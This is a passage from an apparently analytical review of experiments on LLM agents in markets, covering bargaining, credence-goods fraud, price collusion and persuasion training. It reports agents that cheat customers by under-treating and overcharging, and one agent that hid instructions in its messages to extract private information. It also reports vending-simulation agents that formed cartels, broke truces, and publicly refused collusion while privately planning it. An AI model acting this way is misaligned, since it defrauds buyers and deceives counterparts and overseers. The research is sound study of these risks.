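Even if prices had settled at $2, they wouldn't have revealed the agents' values, because price-takers with separable concern for others trade just as selfish ones do. The failure of prices to settle does make price-fixing harder to study. Struski and colleagues warn that prices above the competitive level aren't by themselves good evidence of collusion.

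### What agents know about one another

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) studied how the outcome changes when agents know more about the other side. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and told every agent to maximise its own gains. In most of the tests, copies of one model traded with each other. The agents knew their own values and had either no information, a rough indication or exact knowledge of the other side's. Anyone who builds a market for agents has to decide how much of this information to reveal. One example is Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents negotiate with businesses' agents.

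One test was a simpler double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent submitted a single price without seeing the others' prices. The auction then matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only a ranking of the other agents' values, but 64.1% when they knew the exact values. Grok 4.7 agents dropped from 97.4% to 62.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5 agents barely changed, from 93.6% to 92.0%.

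Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 and a seller's cost is 20. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 80 and the seller might ask for 40, and they trade at 60. Once they know the surplus is 80, the buyer might bid 30 and the seller might ask for 90. Then they don't trade, although any price between 20 and 100 would have left both better off.

An agent that cared only about total surplus wouldn't do this. It wouldn't mind who got the gains, so it would bid the full 100 as a buyer or ask for 20 as a seller, and it would have no reason to change its offer after learning the other side's value. So these agents were trying to get more for themselves. Erdogan and colleagues had told them to, though, so we can't tell whether they would have done it without that instruction.

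More information could also help. When agents bartered two kinds of goods, giving them exact values instead of a ranking cut GPT-6 Sol's realised gains from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, which allowed far more possible exchanges, nine of the ten models did better with exact values. Agents in simple markets could usually find a good trade without exact values, and some used the extra detail to demand a larger share, but agents in complex markets needed that detail to find good trades.

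The study's bargaining game comes closest to showing a preference for fairness. A buyer and a seller negotiated over one item, and Erdogan and colleagues scored the balance of each agreement as

4 × (buyer's share) × (seller's share)

An equal split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. With a limit of two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. If both know the surplus, the negotiation is an ultimatum game.

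In this version, agreements between Claude Opus 5.5 agents scored 0.24 on average, about the same as a 94–6 split. GPT-6 Sol's average was 0.06. In Affonso's ultimatum games, Anthropic's earlier models offered 40 to 50%. The instruction to maximise gains may explain much of the difference, although the models and prompts also differed in other ways.

With a limit of six messages, the average score rose to 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. The models and their instructions were the same, so the near-equal splits depended on the rules. But the rules alone wouldn't make purely selfish agents share equally, because the agent that starts can also make the last offer and demand almost everything. Grok 4.7 agents came close to this, with sellers getting 98.7% of the surplus on average when they started and 17.4% when the buyer started. The other two models might have split the surplus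 more evenly out of a concern for fairness or a habit of compromising after a few rounds of offers.

How honestly an agent bargains can also show its concern for the other side. In one barter negotiation, GPT-5.1 called its new offer "more balanced" even though the offer raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even deal. 凤凰网 also reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one, an agent tried to trick its counterpart into revealing private information by hiding instructions in its messages. An agent that bargains hard without such deception would still satisfy Anthropic's constitution.

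### Changing the disposition and nothing else

Most of these market studies changed the model, the information or the rules, and gave every agent the same selfish goal. Few changed the agents' disposition and kept everything else the same. Project Swap came closest, because Anthropic could re-run the same trading floor with different instructions. But "tough" and "cooperative" can be just bargaining styles, and an agent might cooperate because it expects that to get its owner a better book.

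We therefore can't conclude that competition removed the fairness that models show in dictator games, because the instruction to maximise gains may have removed it before trading began. We also can't conclude that considerate agents get worse deals for their principals. The accommodating buyers in the Yale tournament did badly, but they may also have been less skilled, and the tournament didn't compare them with versions of the same model that had a tougher disposition.

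Researchers have run some markets where sellers can cheat their customers and varied only the sellers' disposition. A similar test for prices would give some copies of one model a concern for customers and have both kinds of agents sell first without rivals and then with them. Suppose the considerate agents leave customers half of the surplus when they have no rivals, and the selfish ones leave 5%. If both kinds leave 90% once five sellers compete, the agents' concern for customers no longer affects the price. Someone who saw only the competitive market might think all the agents were generous.

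## Do prosocial instructions protect customers when sellers can cheat?

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) had AI sellers compete for AI customers and varied only the goal in the sellers' prompts. The sellers had private information that let them cheat. Sellers with a prosocial goal were mostly honest with customers, while sellers with no stated goal cheated about as much as those with a selfish goal. But honest sellers often earned little, and some lost money.

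### Three ways to cheat

A credence good is a service whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, whether it was what they needed. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give car repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city as examples. The seller diagnoses and treats the problem, which allows three kinds of fraud. A garage under-treats if it does a cheap repair that doesn't fix the car. It over-treats if it replaces parts that were working, and it overcharges if it does a cheap repair but bills for an expensive one. A driver can detect under-treatment because the car still doesn't work, but may never discover the other two.

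Erlei and Meub took their market from Dulleck and colleagues' experiment with people. Four sellers compete for four customers, who each have an equal chance of a small or a big problem and don't know which they have. One treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the other costs 6 and solves both. A solution is worth 10 to the customer. Each seller posts a price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. Customers see all the prices and either choose a seller or stay out of the market and receive 1.6. Those who choose a seller must accept the treatment and pay the bill, even if the treatment doesn't solve their problem.

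Honest treatment costs 4 on average, so each visit can create a surplus of 6, and the whole market can create 24 per round.

### What selfish sellers should do

With no rules against fraud, a selfish seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. A customer who expects this has a 50% chance of getting 10, so buying is worth an average of 5 minus the price. That beats the 1.6 from staying out only if the price is 3 or less. The seller earns 1 per customer at a price of 3 and nothing at 2, so competition should bring the price down to 3 but not stop the cheating. Customers then get 2 each on average, and the market produces 12 instead of 24.

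The prediction changes if customers can verify which treatment they received, but not whether they needed it. This rules out overcharging, so a selfish seller provides whichever treatment has the larger markup. At prices of 3 and 6, the cheap treatment earns 1 and the expensive one earns nothing, so the seller under-treats. At 3 and 7, both earn 1, and the seller has no reason to cheat. If sellers are honest whenever cheating gains them nothing, customers can expect 10 − 5 = 5 at these prices. They could expect at most 2 from sellers who always gave the cheap treatment, and at most 3 from those who always gave the expensive one. So in theory, verification and competition together make even selfish sellers honest, and the market produces the full 24.

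### One round

All the agents ran on GPT-5.1, and the sellers came in four versions. Some had no stated goal, and others were told to care only about their own payoff. Inequity-averse sellers were told "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B", where Player B was the customer. Efficiency-loving sellers were told to maximise the combined payoff of seller and customer. Erlei and Meub tested each version under three sets of rules, with 50 one-round markets per combination and 600 in total. Customers never saw the sellers' goals.

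Without rules, the selfish sellers and those with no goal always planned to under-treat and overcharge. The efficiency-loving and inequity-averse sellers planned honest treatment almost every time, apart from some over-treatment by the inequity-averse sellers. Yet customers visited only the efficiency-loving sellers, who set prices of about 2 and 6, while the inequity-averse sellers set prices of about 4 and 8. At prices of 4 and 8, an honest seller leaves the customer with 4 on average, but one who under-treats and overcharges leaves the customer with a loss of 3. Customers couldn't tell which kind of seller they faced, so they stayed away from the inequity-averse sellers and didn't benefit from their honesty.

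Verification didn't help in the way the theory predicts. Sellers with no goal set prices of about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, which gave them a larger markup on the cheap one. Customers should have expected to get only 1, less than by staying out, but they all came, and the sellers planned to under-treat them. The selfish sellers set prices of about 5 and 9, with equal markups, and no customers came. The customers were right to stay away because these sellers also mostly planned to under-treat, even though they would have earned nothing extra by doing so.

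Under the third set of rules, liability, sellers had to solve the customer's problem. Every customer then took part, whatever the sellers' goals.

### Sixteen rounds

Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets, 15 for each combination of goal and rules. Agents could see their own past results. Prices fell in the early rounds, and most customers soon took part. The table shows averages per round for markets with anonymous sellers and no rules. The last row shows Dulleck and colleagues' results for people.

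| Sellers | Big problems under-treated | Price paid | Income per seller | Income per customer | Market total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no stated goal | 99.8% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 14.6 |
| AI, self-interested | 100% | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 15.2 |
| AI, inequity-averse | 2% | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| AI, efficiency-loving | 6% | 3.4 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| People | 73% | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 14.3 |

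The goal in the prompt almost completely determined whether customers with big problems got the treatment they needed. The benefit of honest sellers was probably larger than the difference in market totals. If sellers always under-treat and half of all problems are big, a market can't produce more than 12 per round on average, yet the self-interested sellers' markets produced 15.2. This seems to have been luck, since the published averages imply that about 69% of the customers who visited a seller in those markets had small problems. With an even mix of big and small problems, honest sellers would have raised the total by more than 80%.

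The inequity-averse sellers did not achieve the equality they were supposed to care about. Honest sellers who charged 6 and 8 would have split the surplus equally with customers, 3 each. Instead, prices fell until customers had all of it, much as in the market games. But the sellers kept providing the right treatment for big problems, so their concern for customers still affected what they did after agreeing on a price.

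### Honest sellers who lose money

Across markets with anonymous and recognisable sellers, each group of four efficiency-loving sellers lost about 60 over the 16 rounds, or 15 per seller, while their four customers gained 405. Customers in the anonymous markets paid 3.4 on average, less than the 4 that honest treatment costs, so a real firm that priced this way would eventually go bankrupt.

Sellers can be honest without such losses. A seller who charged 3 and 7 and treated everyone honestly would earn 1 per customer and leave the customer with 5, twice what customers got from the self-interested sellers. The sellers lost money because their goal gave them no reason to cover their costs, since the total payoff doesn't depend on how the price divides it. A very low price can even raise the total by bringing in customers who would otherwise stay out.

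The same goal can also lead to high prices. In an earlier experiment, Erlei (2025, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*) gave the instruction to sellers running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When these sellers were liable for solving the problem, all the customers came anyway, and the sellers overcharged them in 92% of the cases where they could. The sellers got 64% of the market's income. A business using this instruction would therefore need to add guidance on prices.

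### Recognising sellers and checking their work

In half of the 16-round markets, customers could recognise sellers they had used before. There were no public ratings, so customers knew only their own experience. In theory, being recognised shouldn't change what selfish sellers do. They will cheat in the last round whatever happens, so customers have no reason to reward honesty in the round before. Sellers will therefore cheat in that round too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round.

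Over 16 rounds, letting customers recognise sellers reportedly raised the four customers' combined income from 103 to 184 when sellers had no stated goal, but lowered it from 160 to 55 when sellers were self-interested. Erlei and Meub conclude that reputation has ambiguous effects, but much of the difference again seems to be luck. The self-interested sellers under-treated every customer with a big problem and charged about 4 whether or not they were recognisable, so recognition can hardly have lowered their customers' income by 105. The averages imply that small problems made up about 69% of visits when these sellers were anonymous but only 48% when they were recognisable.

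The treatments customers received are better evidence than the incomes, and they show a modest benefit from letting customers recognise sellers. Sellers with no stated goal under-treated 87% of big problems when customers could recognise the sellers, compared with nearly all when they couldn't. Sellers had little reason to improve further, because customers kept coming back as long as prices were low.

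Public ratings may not be enough to protect customers either. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o sellers of products whose quality buyers discovered only after the purchase. Buyers could publicly rate each product with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The sellers, whose goal was profit, still misrepresented quality when ratings were the only check on them.

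Verification also failed to make GPT-5.1 sellers honest over 16 rounds. Sellers with no stated goal competed mainly on the price of the cheap treatment. In the anonymous markets, those who attracted customers charged about 2.7 for it and 5.5 for the expensive one. They under-treated every customer with a big problem, which earned them 0.7 per customer, while proper treatment would have lost them 0.5.

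Considerate sellers earned more with verification than without it. Inequity-averse sellers earned 0.85 per round when anonymous and 1.15 when customers could recognise them, while self-interested sellers earned 0.54 and 0.85. Even the efficiency-loving sellers made a small profit. But all the sellers in a market had the same goal, so considerate and selfish sellers never competed for the same customers. In the anonymous markets, customers paid inequity-averse sellers 5.8 on average and self-interested sellers 2.7. Since GPT-5.1 customers chose mostly by price, a selfish seller might well have taken customers from an inequity-averse one.

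### How fairness can hurt a customer

Inequity-averse sellers also wasted money by giving the expensive treatment to customers with small problems. In the anonymous markets, they did this to 26% of those customers when there were no rules and to 39% when customers could verify the treatment.

Suppose a seller charges 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. When the customer has a small problem, the cheap treatment leaves the seller with 2 and the customer with 6, while the expensive treatment leaves both with 2. A seller who dislikes having less than the customer can therefore remove the gap without losing anything, but the customer loses 4. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula with α = 1, the seller's utility is 2 − 4 = −2 from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one.

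People do this too. When each customer faced only one seller, 38% of Dulleck and colleagues' sellers who charged 4 and 8 under verification over-treated. Dulleck and colleagues use this to explain why verification worked less well than the theory predicts. Sellers' concern for payoffs other than their own can only improve the outcome without rules, where selfish sellers already cheat as much as they can, and can only worsen it under verification with equal markups, where selfish sellers are already honest. A developer who prompts a seller to "be fair" may therefore want to make clear that fairness doesn't include making the customer worse off.

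Dulleck and colleagues call verification's effect on people "at best a minor" one, while Erlei and Meub regard it as strong. Each description fits a different part of the same data. When each customer faced a single seller, markets realised 18% of the possible gains without verification and 16% with it. When four anonymous sellers competed, verification raised the figure from 13% to 34%.

### People cheat less consistently

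The human sellers in the table under-treated less often than AI sellers with no stated goal, but far more often than considerate AI sellers. The human figure is an average, and individuals differed widely. In the version without rules or competition, 27% of human sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and 29% always provided the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Human and AI incomes aren't directly comparable, because a human seller with no customers received 1.6 and an AI seller received nothing.

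In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, competition lowered prices by about 2 but had no clear effect on cheating. With no rules and anonymous sellers, people under-treated 53% of big problems when each customer faced one seller and 73% when four sellers competed, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Erlei and Meub tested only competitive markets, so their results show that agents with prosocial instructions can stay honest while they compete, but not whether competition made any of the agents less honest.

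### How much depends on the prompt?

The considerate sellers got their only goal from a sentence in a prompt, not from training. A business's agent would normally also have to make money for the business, and the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5.1 would act if it were prompted to pursue both profit and fairness.

Even the sellers with no stated goal had instructions to pretend to be a participant, stay in character and find a strategy for the game. Their prompt called them "Player A" and didn't mention patients or broken cars. A model could reasonably take this as a request to win a game, so the results may exaggerate how often it would cheat a real customer.

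Role prompts can strongly affect which outcome agents reach. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) compared small open models with and without personas in a game that could end in a green transition or a tragedy of the commons, where everyone overuses a shared resource. When Qwen-32B agents had no personas and could see the payoffs, 89% of the equilibria they reached were tragedies. With personas, more than 99% of the models' equilibria were green transitions. But two of the other models never reached the tragedy, even without personas.

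GPT-5.1 cheated without a stated goal, and Erlei had already found a strong tendency to do the same in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. The closest evidence on newer models comes from haggling. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over groceries. In some negotiations, one agent knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. Another model then rated how honest the better-informed agent had been about its limit, from 0 to 4. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

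Bluffing about a price limit is common in haggling and less serious than selling someone a repair that doesn't work. These ratings don't measure how often the newer models would under-treat a customer, but they are a reason not to assume the problem has gone away.

### Showing customers the agent's goal

In the GPT-5.1 markets, customers couldn't see which sellers intended to be honest. Erlei's 2025 study tested what happens when they can, using people as experts and customers. The experts could set prices and choose treatments themselves or delegate both to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one version, those who delegated also chose the agent's goal from the same four options. Most experts delegated, and a small majority of them chose a goal that took account of the customer's payoff. They didn't know that customers might see their choice.

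Without rules against fraud, the selfish agent charged 3 for the cheap treatment and 5 for the expensive one, while the efficiency-loving agent charged 4 and 8. The selfish agent's prices were lower, but it always provided the cheap treatment and billed for the expensive one, which left its customers with nothing on average. An honest agent charging 4 and 8 would leave them with 4 and still earn 2 per customer. So Claude's efficiency-loving agent, unlike GPT-5.1's, could profit honestly.

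Efficiency-loving agents competed directly with selfish ones, and they attracted more customers only when customers could see the agents' goals. When the goals were hidden, 53% of customers chose a selfish agent and 20% chose an efficiency-loving one. With visible goals, those shares were 11% and 58%, the market's efficiency rose from 52% to 74%, and customers' average income rose from 1.7 to 2.9. Experts' average income barely changed, from 1.4 to 1.5.

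Experts earned the most, 1.9 on average, in another version where every agent was selfish and customers couldn't see this. Experts would therefore have a reason to hide a selfish goal, or to display a considerate one while the agent followed another. Customers in the experiment could trust the goals they saw because Erlei displayed the agents' real ones. Erlei points out that customers in an ordinary market would probably not trust such a display unless someone enforced it. A seller could also change the prompt after showing it to customers.

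## Can kindness between sellers harm buyers?

Erlei and Meub told their considerate sellers to think of the customer. An agent that has learned to be considerate in general might also think of its competitors, who lose money when it cuts its price. Concern for competitors can leave buyers worse off. Two sellers who care about each other's profits but not about buyers will charge as much as a monopolist.

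### Two sellers, one market

Economists often study this with the Cournot game, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Suppose two sellers have no costs and the price is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. If one seller produces 4, the other earns q(8 − q) by producing q, and earns the most when q is also 4. Selfish sellers therefore produce 4 each, and the price is 4.

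If each seller values the other's profit as much as its own, both want to maximize joint revenue, Q(12 − Q), which peaks at Q = 6. They produce 3 each, and the price rises to 6. If they also value buyers' gains as much as their own profit, they want to maximize total surplus, so they keep producing as long as anyone values another unit. They produce 6 each, and the price falls to 0.

| What each seller counts | Output per seller | Price | Profit per seller | Buyers' gain | Total |
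|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Both sellers' profits | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Both sellers' profits and buyers' gains | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

When the sellers care about each other, they gain 4 together but buyers lose 14, so total surplus falls by 10. Developers who train agents to avoid destructive undercutting risk a similar outcome.

Partial concern works the same way. Let w be the weight a seller gives to its rival's profit and v the weight it gives to buyers' gains. When seller 1 produces slightly more, its own profit changes by 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ per unit, its rival loses q₂ and buyers gain q₁ + q₂. Each seller stops where the weighted sum of these effects is zero, which gives an output per seller of

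q = 12 / (3 + w − 2v)

Each seller produces more than the 4 that a selfish seller would only if v is more than half of w. Buyers are therefore harmed here when sellers care only about each other, but helped by a general concern for others. For example, sellers who value everyone else's money at half their own would produce 4.8 each and charge 2.4.

Costs limit how far sellers can lower the price to help buyers. They can break even at a price of 0 only because production is free and they have no other costs. If each seller also had to pay a rent of 10, the lowest price that would cover it would be 2, with each producing 5. Sellers who cared only about total surplus would push the price lower and lose money, as GPT-5.1's efficiency-loving sellers did.

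A dislike of unequal profits can also keep prices high. Suppose both sellers produce 3, and one considers producing 4. Its profit would rise from 18 to 20, while its rival's would fall to 15. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a seller with β = 0.25 loses 1.25 of utility from being 5 ahead, so it still gains by expanding. With β = 0.6 it loses 3, so it does not expand. Two sellers with β above 0.5 can keep to the monopoly output even in a single round if each expects the other to.

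### Patience can look like kindness

Selfish sellers can reach the same price if they expect to meet again. When both produce 3, a seller that switches to 4.5, its most profitable reply, earns 20.25 that round instead of 18. If its rival responds by producing 4 from then on, the seller earns 16 in every later round. Switching therefore gains it 2.25 once and loses it 2 in each later round, so continuing to produce 3 is more profitable if the seller values a unit of profit next round at more than about 53% of a unit this round. This is collusion, which means sellers jointly keeping prices above the competitive level, with or without an explicit agreement.

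A last round would help separate the two motives, because a selfish seller should switch to 4.5, while one that fully values its rival's profit should stay at 3. But copies of one model might also stay at 3 because each expects the other to choose as it does. Pairing the agent with a program that always produces 3 would rule out both this expectation and fear of retaliation as explanations.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents play a Cournot game with the same payoffs as two sellers facing a price of 15 − Q, where Q is their total output. Selfish players would produce 5 each, and 3.75 each gives the highest joint profit. The agents started at 5, one cut its output to 4 in the second round, and both were at 3.75 by the fifth. Yao and colleagues call this the social optimum and attribute it to the agents' reasoning about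 fairness, but their optimum counts only the two players' payoffs. If the players were sellers, the price would have risen from 5 to 7.5 and buyers' gains would have fallen from 50 to about 28.

The agents stopped cooperating when it was no longer profitable. Near the end of the game, one agent raised its output to 4.5, and in the last round an agent produced 5.25, exactly the selfish best response. Yao and colleagues describe this as altruism that declines as fewer rounds remain, but self-interest explains it at least as well. The agents may also have been coached to cooperate. In the cooperative prompt they print, which is for a different game, Yao and colleagues explain that everyone profits by holding back and advise the agent to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. Agents told to think only of the current round played selfishly.

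### Agents that set prices

In most research on collusion by language models, sellers choose prices rather than quantities. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer started this line of work in 2024 with two GPT-4 agents selling similar but not identical products over 300 rounds. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its price alone, is about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, and they could see past prices and keep notes. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although the agents couldn't communicate and nobody had mentioned coordination. Small changes in the wording of the prompt affected how far prices rose, and the agents' notes included concerns about price wars.

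Agents that fear a price war seem to be thinking ahead. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the role of foresight more directly. They told some agents to maximise profit over a long period and others to consider only the short term. The agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
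| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| Two patient, of different model sizes | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

If the agents had also cared about each other's profits, the short-sighted pairs should have charged more than the competitive price. They didn't, so the instruction to think ahead seems to account for the high prices. The agents could still have a weak concern for rivals that an order to maximise profit overrides.

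Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ, as they usually would in real markets. Lee found that collusion depends on which models are in the market. He had four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, using different combinations of small, cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and ran each combination 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Markets of four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, compared with 72% for four Gemini agents and 24% for four DeepSeek agents. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets where all four sellers used the same model, though the market with one agent of each kind was less collusive than the same-model average.

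The OpenAI model was GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated in Affonso's dilemmas. In its markets, sellers captured none of the extra profit, but buyers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level. A lack of cooperation between sellers therefore doesn't guarantee low prices.

Gemini's conduct in the mixed markets is consistent with both generosity and self-interest. It set the highest prices, and its rivals charged a few cents less and took many of its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. It earned the least of the three models that colluded. A selfish seller can also behave this way, since a smaller share of a high-priced market may be worth more than an equal share of a low-priced one. Lee points out that the economic theory of price leadership predicts the same pattern for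 sellers who care only about profit.

The information an agent receives can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had two agents, usually running on Gemini 3 Flash, sell identical goods. The cheaper seller got every customer, and sellers with equal prices split them. When the agents set a price each round and saw the full history of both sellers' prices, they kept prices high, and buyers got only 15% of the surplus. Buyers got 95% when the agents instead saw a summary of their own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose the probabilities a computer used to draw their prices.

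In a related market, Bichler and colleagues changed these features separately. Having agents choose probabilities instead of a single price made little difference, while hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. Agents that could track their rival's prices often wrote about avoiding price wars, and sometimes turned down a profitable undercut because they expected the rival to charge less later. Such an agent holds back for its own benefit. The reasons the agents wrote may not have caused their behaviour, but they fit the effect of hiding prices. An agent that simply wanted its rival to prosper would have had reason to hold back whether or not it could see the rival's prices.

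### Cartels among vending machines

Unlike the agents in these pricing studies, those in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, can talk to one another. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and tries to end with the most money. In the test of Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes on *Andon Labs*.

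Several Claude models have fixed prices on Vending-Bench. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" According to Claude World, the model had recruited all three of its competitors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the later Opus 4.8 as better aligned but worse at making money. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier models had.

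Claude Fable 5 reversed that trend. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. In one case, Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Buyers would pay the same whether it joined the cartel or only matched its prices, so a rule against explicit agreements wouldn't have protected them.

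The agents also broke agreements with one another. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks they were all buying for $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and ways to divide up products.

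An agent that cared about its rivals would not lure them into an agreement in order to undercut them, so the betrayals suggest that the agents were seeking profit. The betrayals also helped buyers a little, because a cartel is hard to maintain when its members cheat. More trustworthy agents could be worse for buyers. If a developer made agents keep their promises to everyone but did not stop them from promising to fix prices, their cartels would last longer.

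### When the buyer is a real person

Concern for buyers should discourage collusion, and there is some evidence that it does among people. In *Social Preferences and Collusion*, Cotten, Li and Santore (2020) had pairs of people act as sellers in a repeated game. In one version, a third participant played the consumer and earned something only if the sellers failed to collude on low output. In the other version, nobody played the consumer. Sellers produced the collusive quantities less often and earned less when a person played the consumer.

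The sellers had the same chances to reward and punish each other in both versions, so foresight alone can't explain the difference. But the design probably made concern for buyers easier to act on than in most markets. Collusion left one particular person with nothing, whereas a real cartel usually takes a little from each of many strangers.

The AI pricing studies resemble the version without a human consumer. A formula determined how much the agents sold, and Lee's prompt, for example, mentioned firms, costs and demand but not people. The agents might behave differently if they believed real customers were paying. Researchers could test this by repeating Cotten and colleagues' comparison with agents, describing the buyers either as a computer program or as people whose losses the experimenters would make real. If the agents charged people less while their rivals and profits stayed the same,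 that would be evidence of concern for buyers.

### Training a moral seller

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained a moral preference into GPT-4o and then had it set prices. They used a model of moral choice that economists call *homo moralis*, which combines self-interest with Kant's idea of acting as you would want everyone to act. Its utility is

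U = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what the other is expected to do) + κ × (own payoff if the other did the same)

The researchers set κ to 0.5, which gives both parts equal weight. The training examples came from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and each example included step-by-step reasoning to the choice with the highest utility. They also trained a "rational" version the same way, with κ set to 0.

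They then ran Fish and colleagues' two-seller pricing game for 300 rounds, three times per pairing, with prompts that stressed either long-run profit or the advantages of undercutting. The competitive price was again 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. The table shows average prices in the last 20 rounds.

| Sellers | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
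| Two rational agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agents charged the least under both prompts. Lu and colleagues think the agents' price of 1.44, slightly below the competitive level, is consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt.

But the trained formula implies higher prices. If a seller considers what would happen if the other seller did the same, the best price for both is the monopoly price. In the Cournot example, such sellers would each produce 12/(3 + κ), the same as altruists who give their rival's profit a weight of κ. With κ at 0.5, the price would be 5.14 instead of 4. In Lu and colleagues' game, the formula gives a price of about 1.71 even in a single round, well above the 1.44 that the moral agents charged.

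The training therefore seems to have changed something else, either instead of the intended preference or as well as it. The rational agents also charged less than untrained GPT-4o, so part of the drop may come from training on payoff calculations of any kind. The rest of the drop is 0.09 under one prompt and 0.04 under the other, from three runs each. The model may also have learned a looser idea of being moral that includes customers.

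Untrained GPT-4o charged the most and had also been the most cooperative of the three in the prisoner's dilemma. Lu and colleagues estimated its β at 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. By the earlier calculation, two sellers with a β that high could stay at the monopoly output without the threat of retaliation. GPT-4o's high prices under the long-run prompt fit that explanation, but they dropped by 0.31 when the prompt stressed undercutting, so its dislike of inequality can't fully explain them.

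Dewatripont and Tirole's Kantian sellers treated the public well because their preferences took into account the harm they did to it. The formula in this experiment includes only the seller's own payoff, so buyers benefit only by accident. To protect them, the formula would need a term for buyers' gains. With κ at 0.5, any weight above 0.25 on those gains would bring the price in the Cournot example below 4, the price with selfish sellers.

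## Does training for market success change an agent's values?

Lu and colleagues trained their moral sellers before putting them in a market. A business could instead train its agent by rewarding whatever wins customers. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both became more persuasive, and in most of the tests they also became less truthful or more inflammatory.

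### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou gave the models three tasks: turning an Amazon description of an electronic product into a sales pitch, a congressional candidate's biography into a campaign speech, and a news article into a social media post that would get likes. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 others for testing.

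GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each item, every character read two competing messages, gave its thoughts and chose one. The characters saw only the messages, not the source, so they couldn't tell whether a claim was true.

The researchers compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages, the audience votes, and the model learns to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of both messages.

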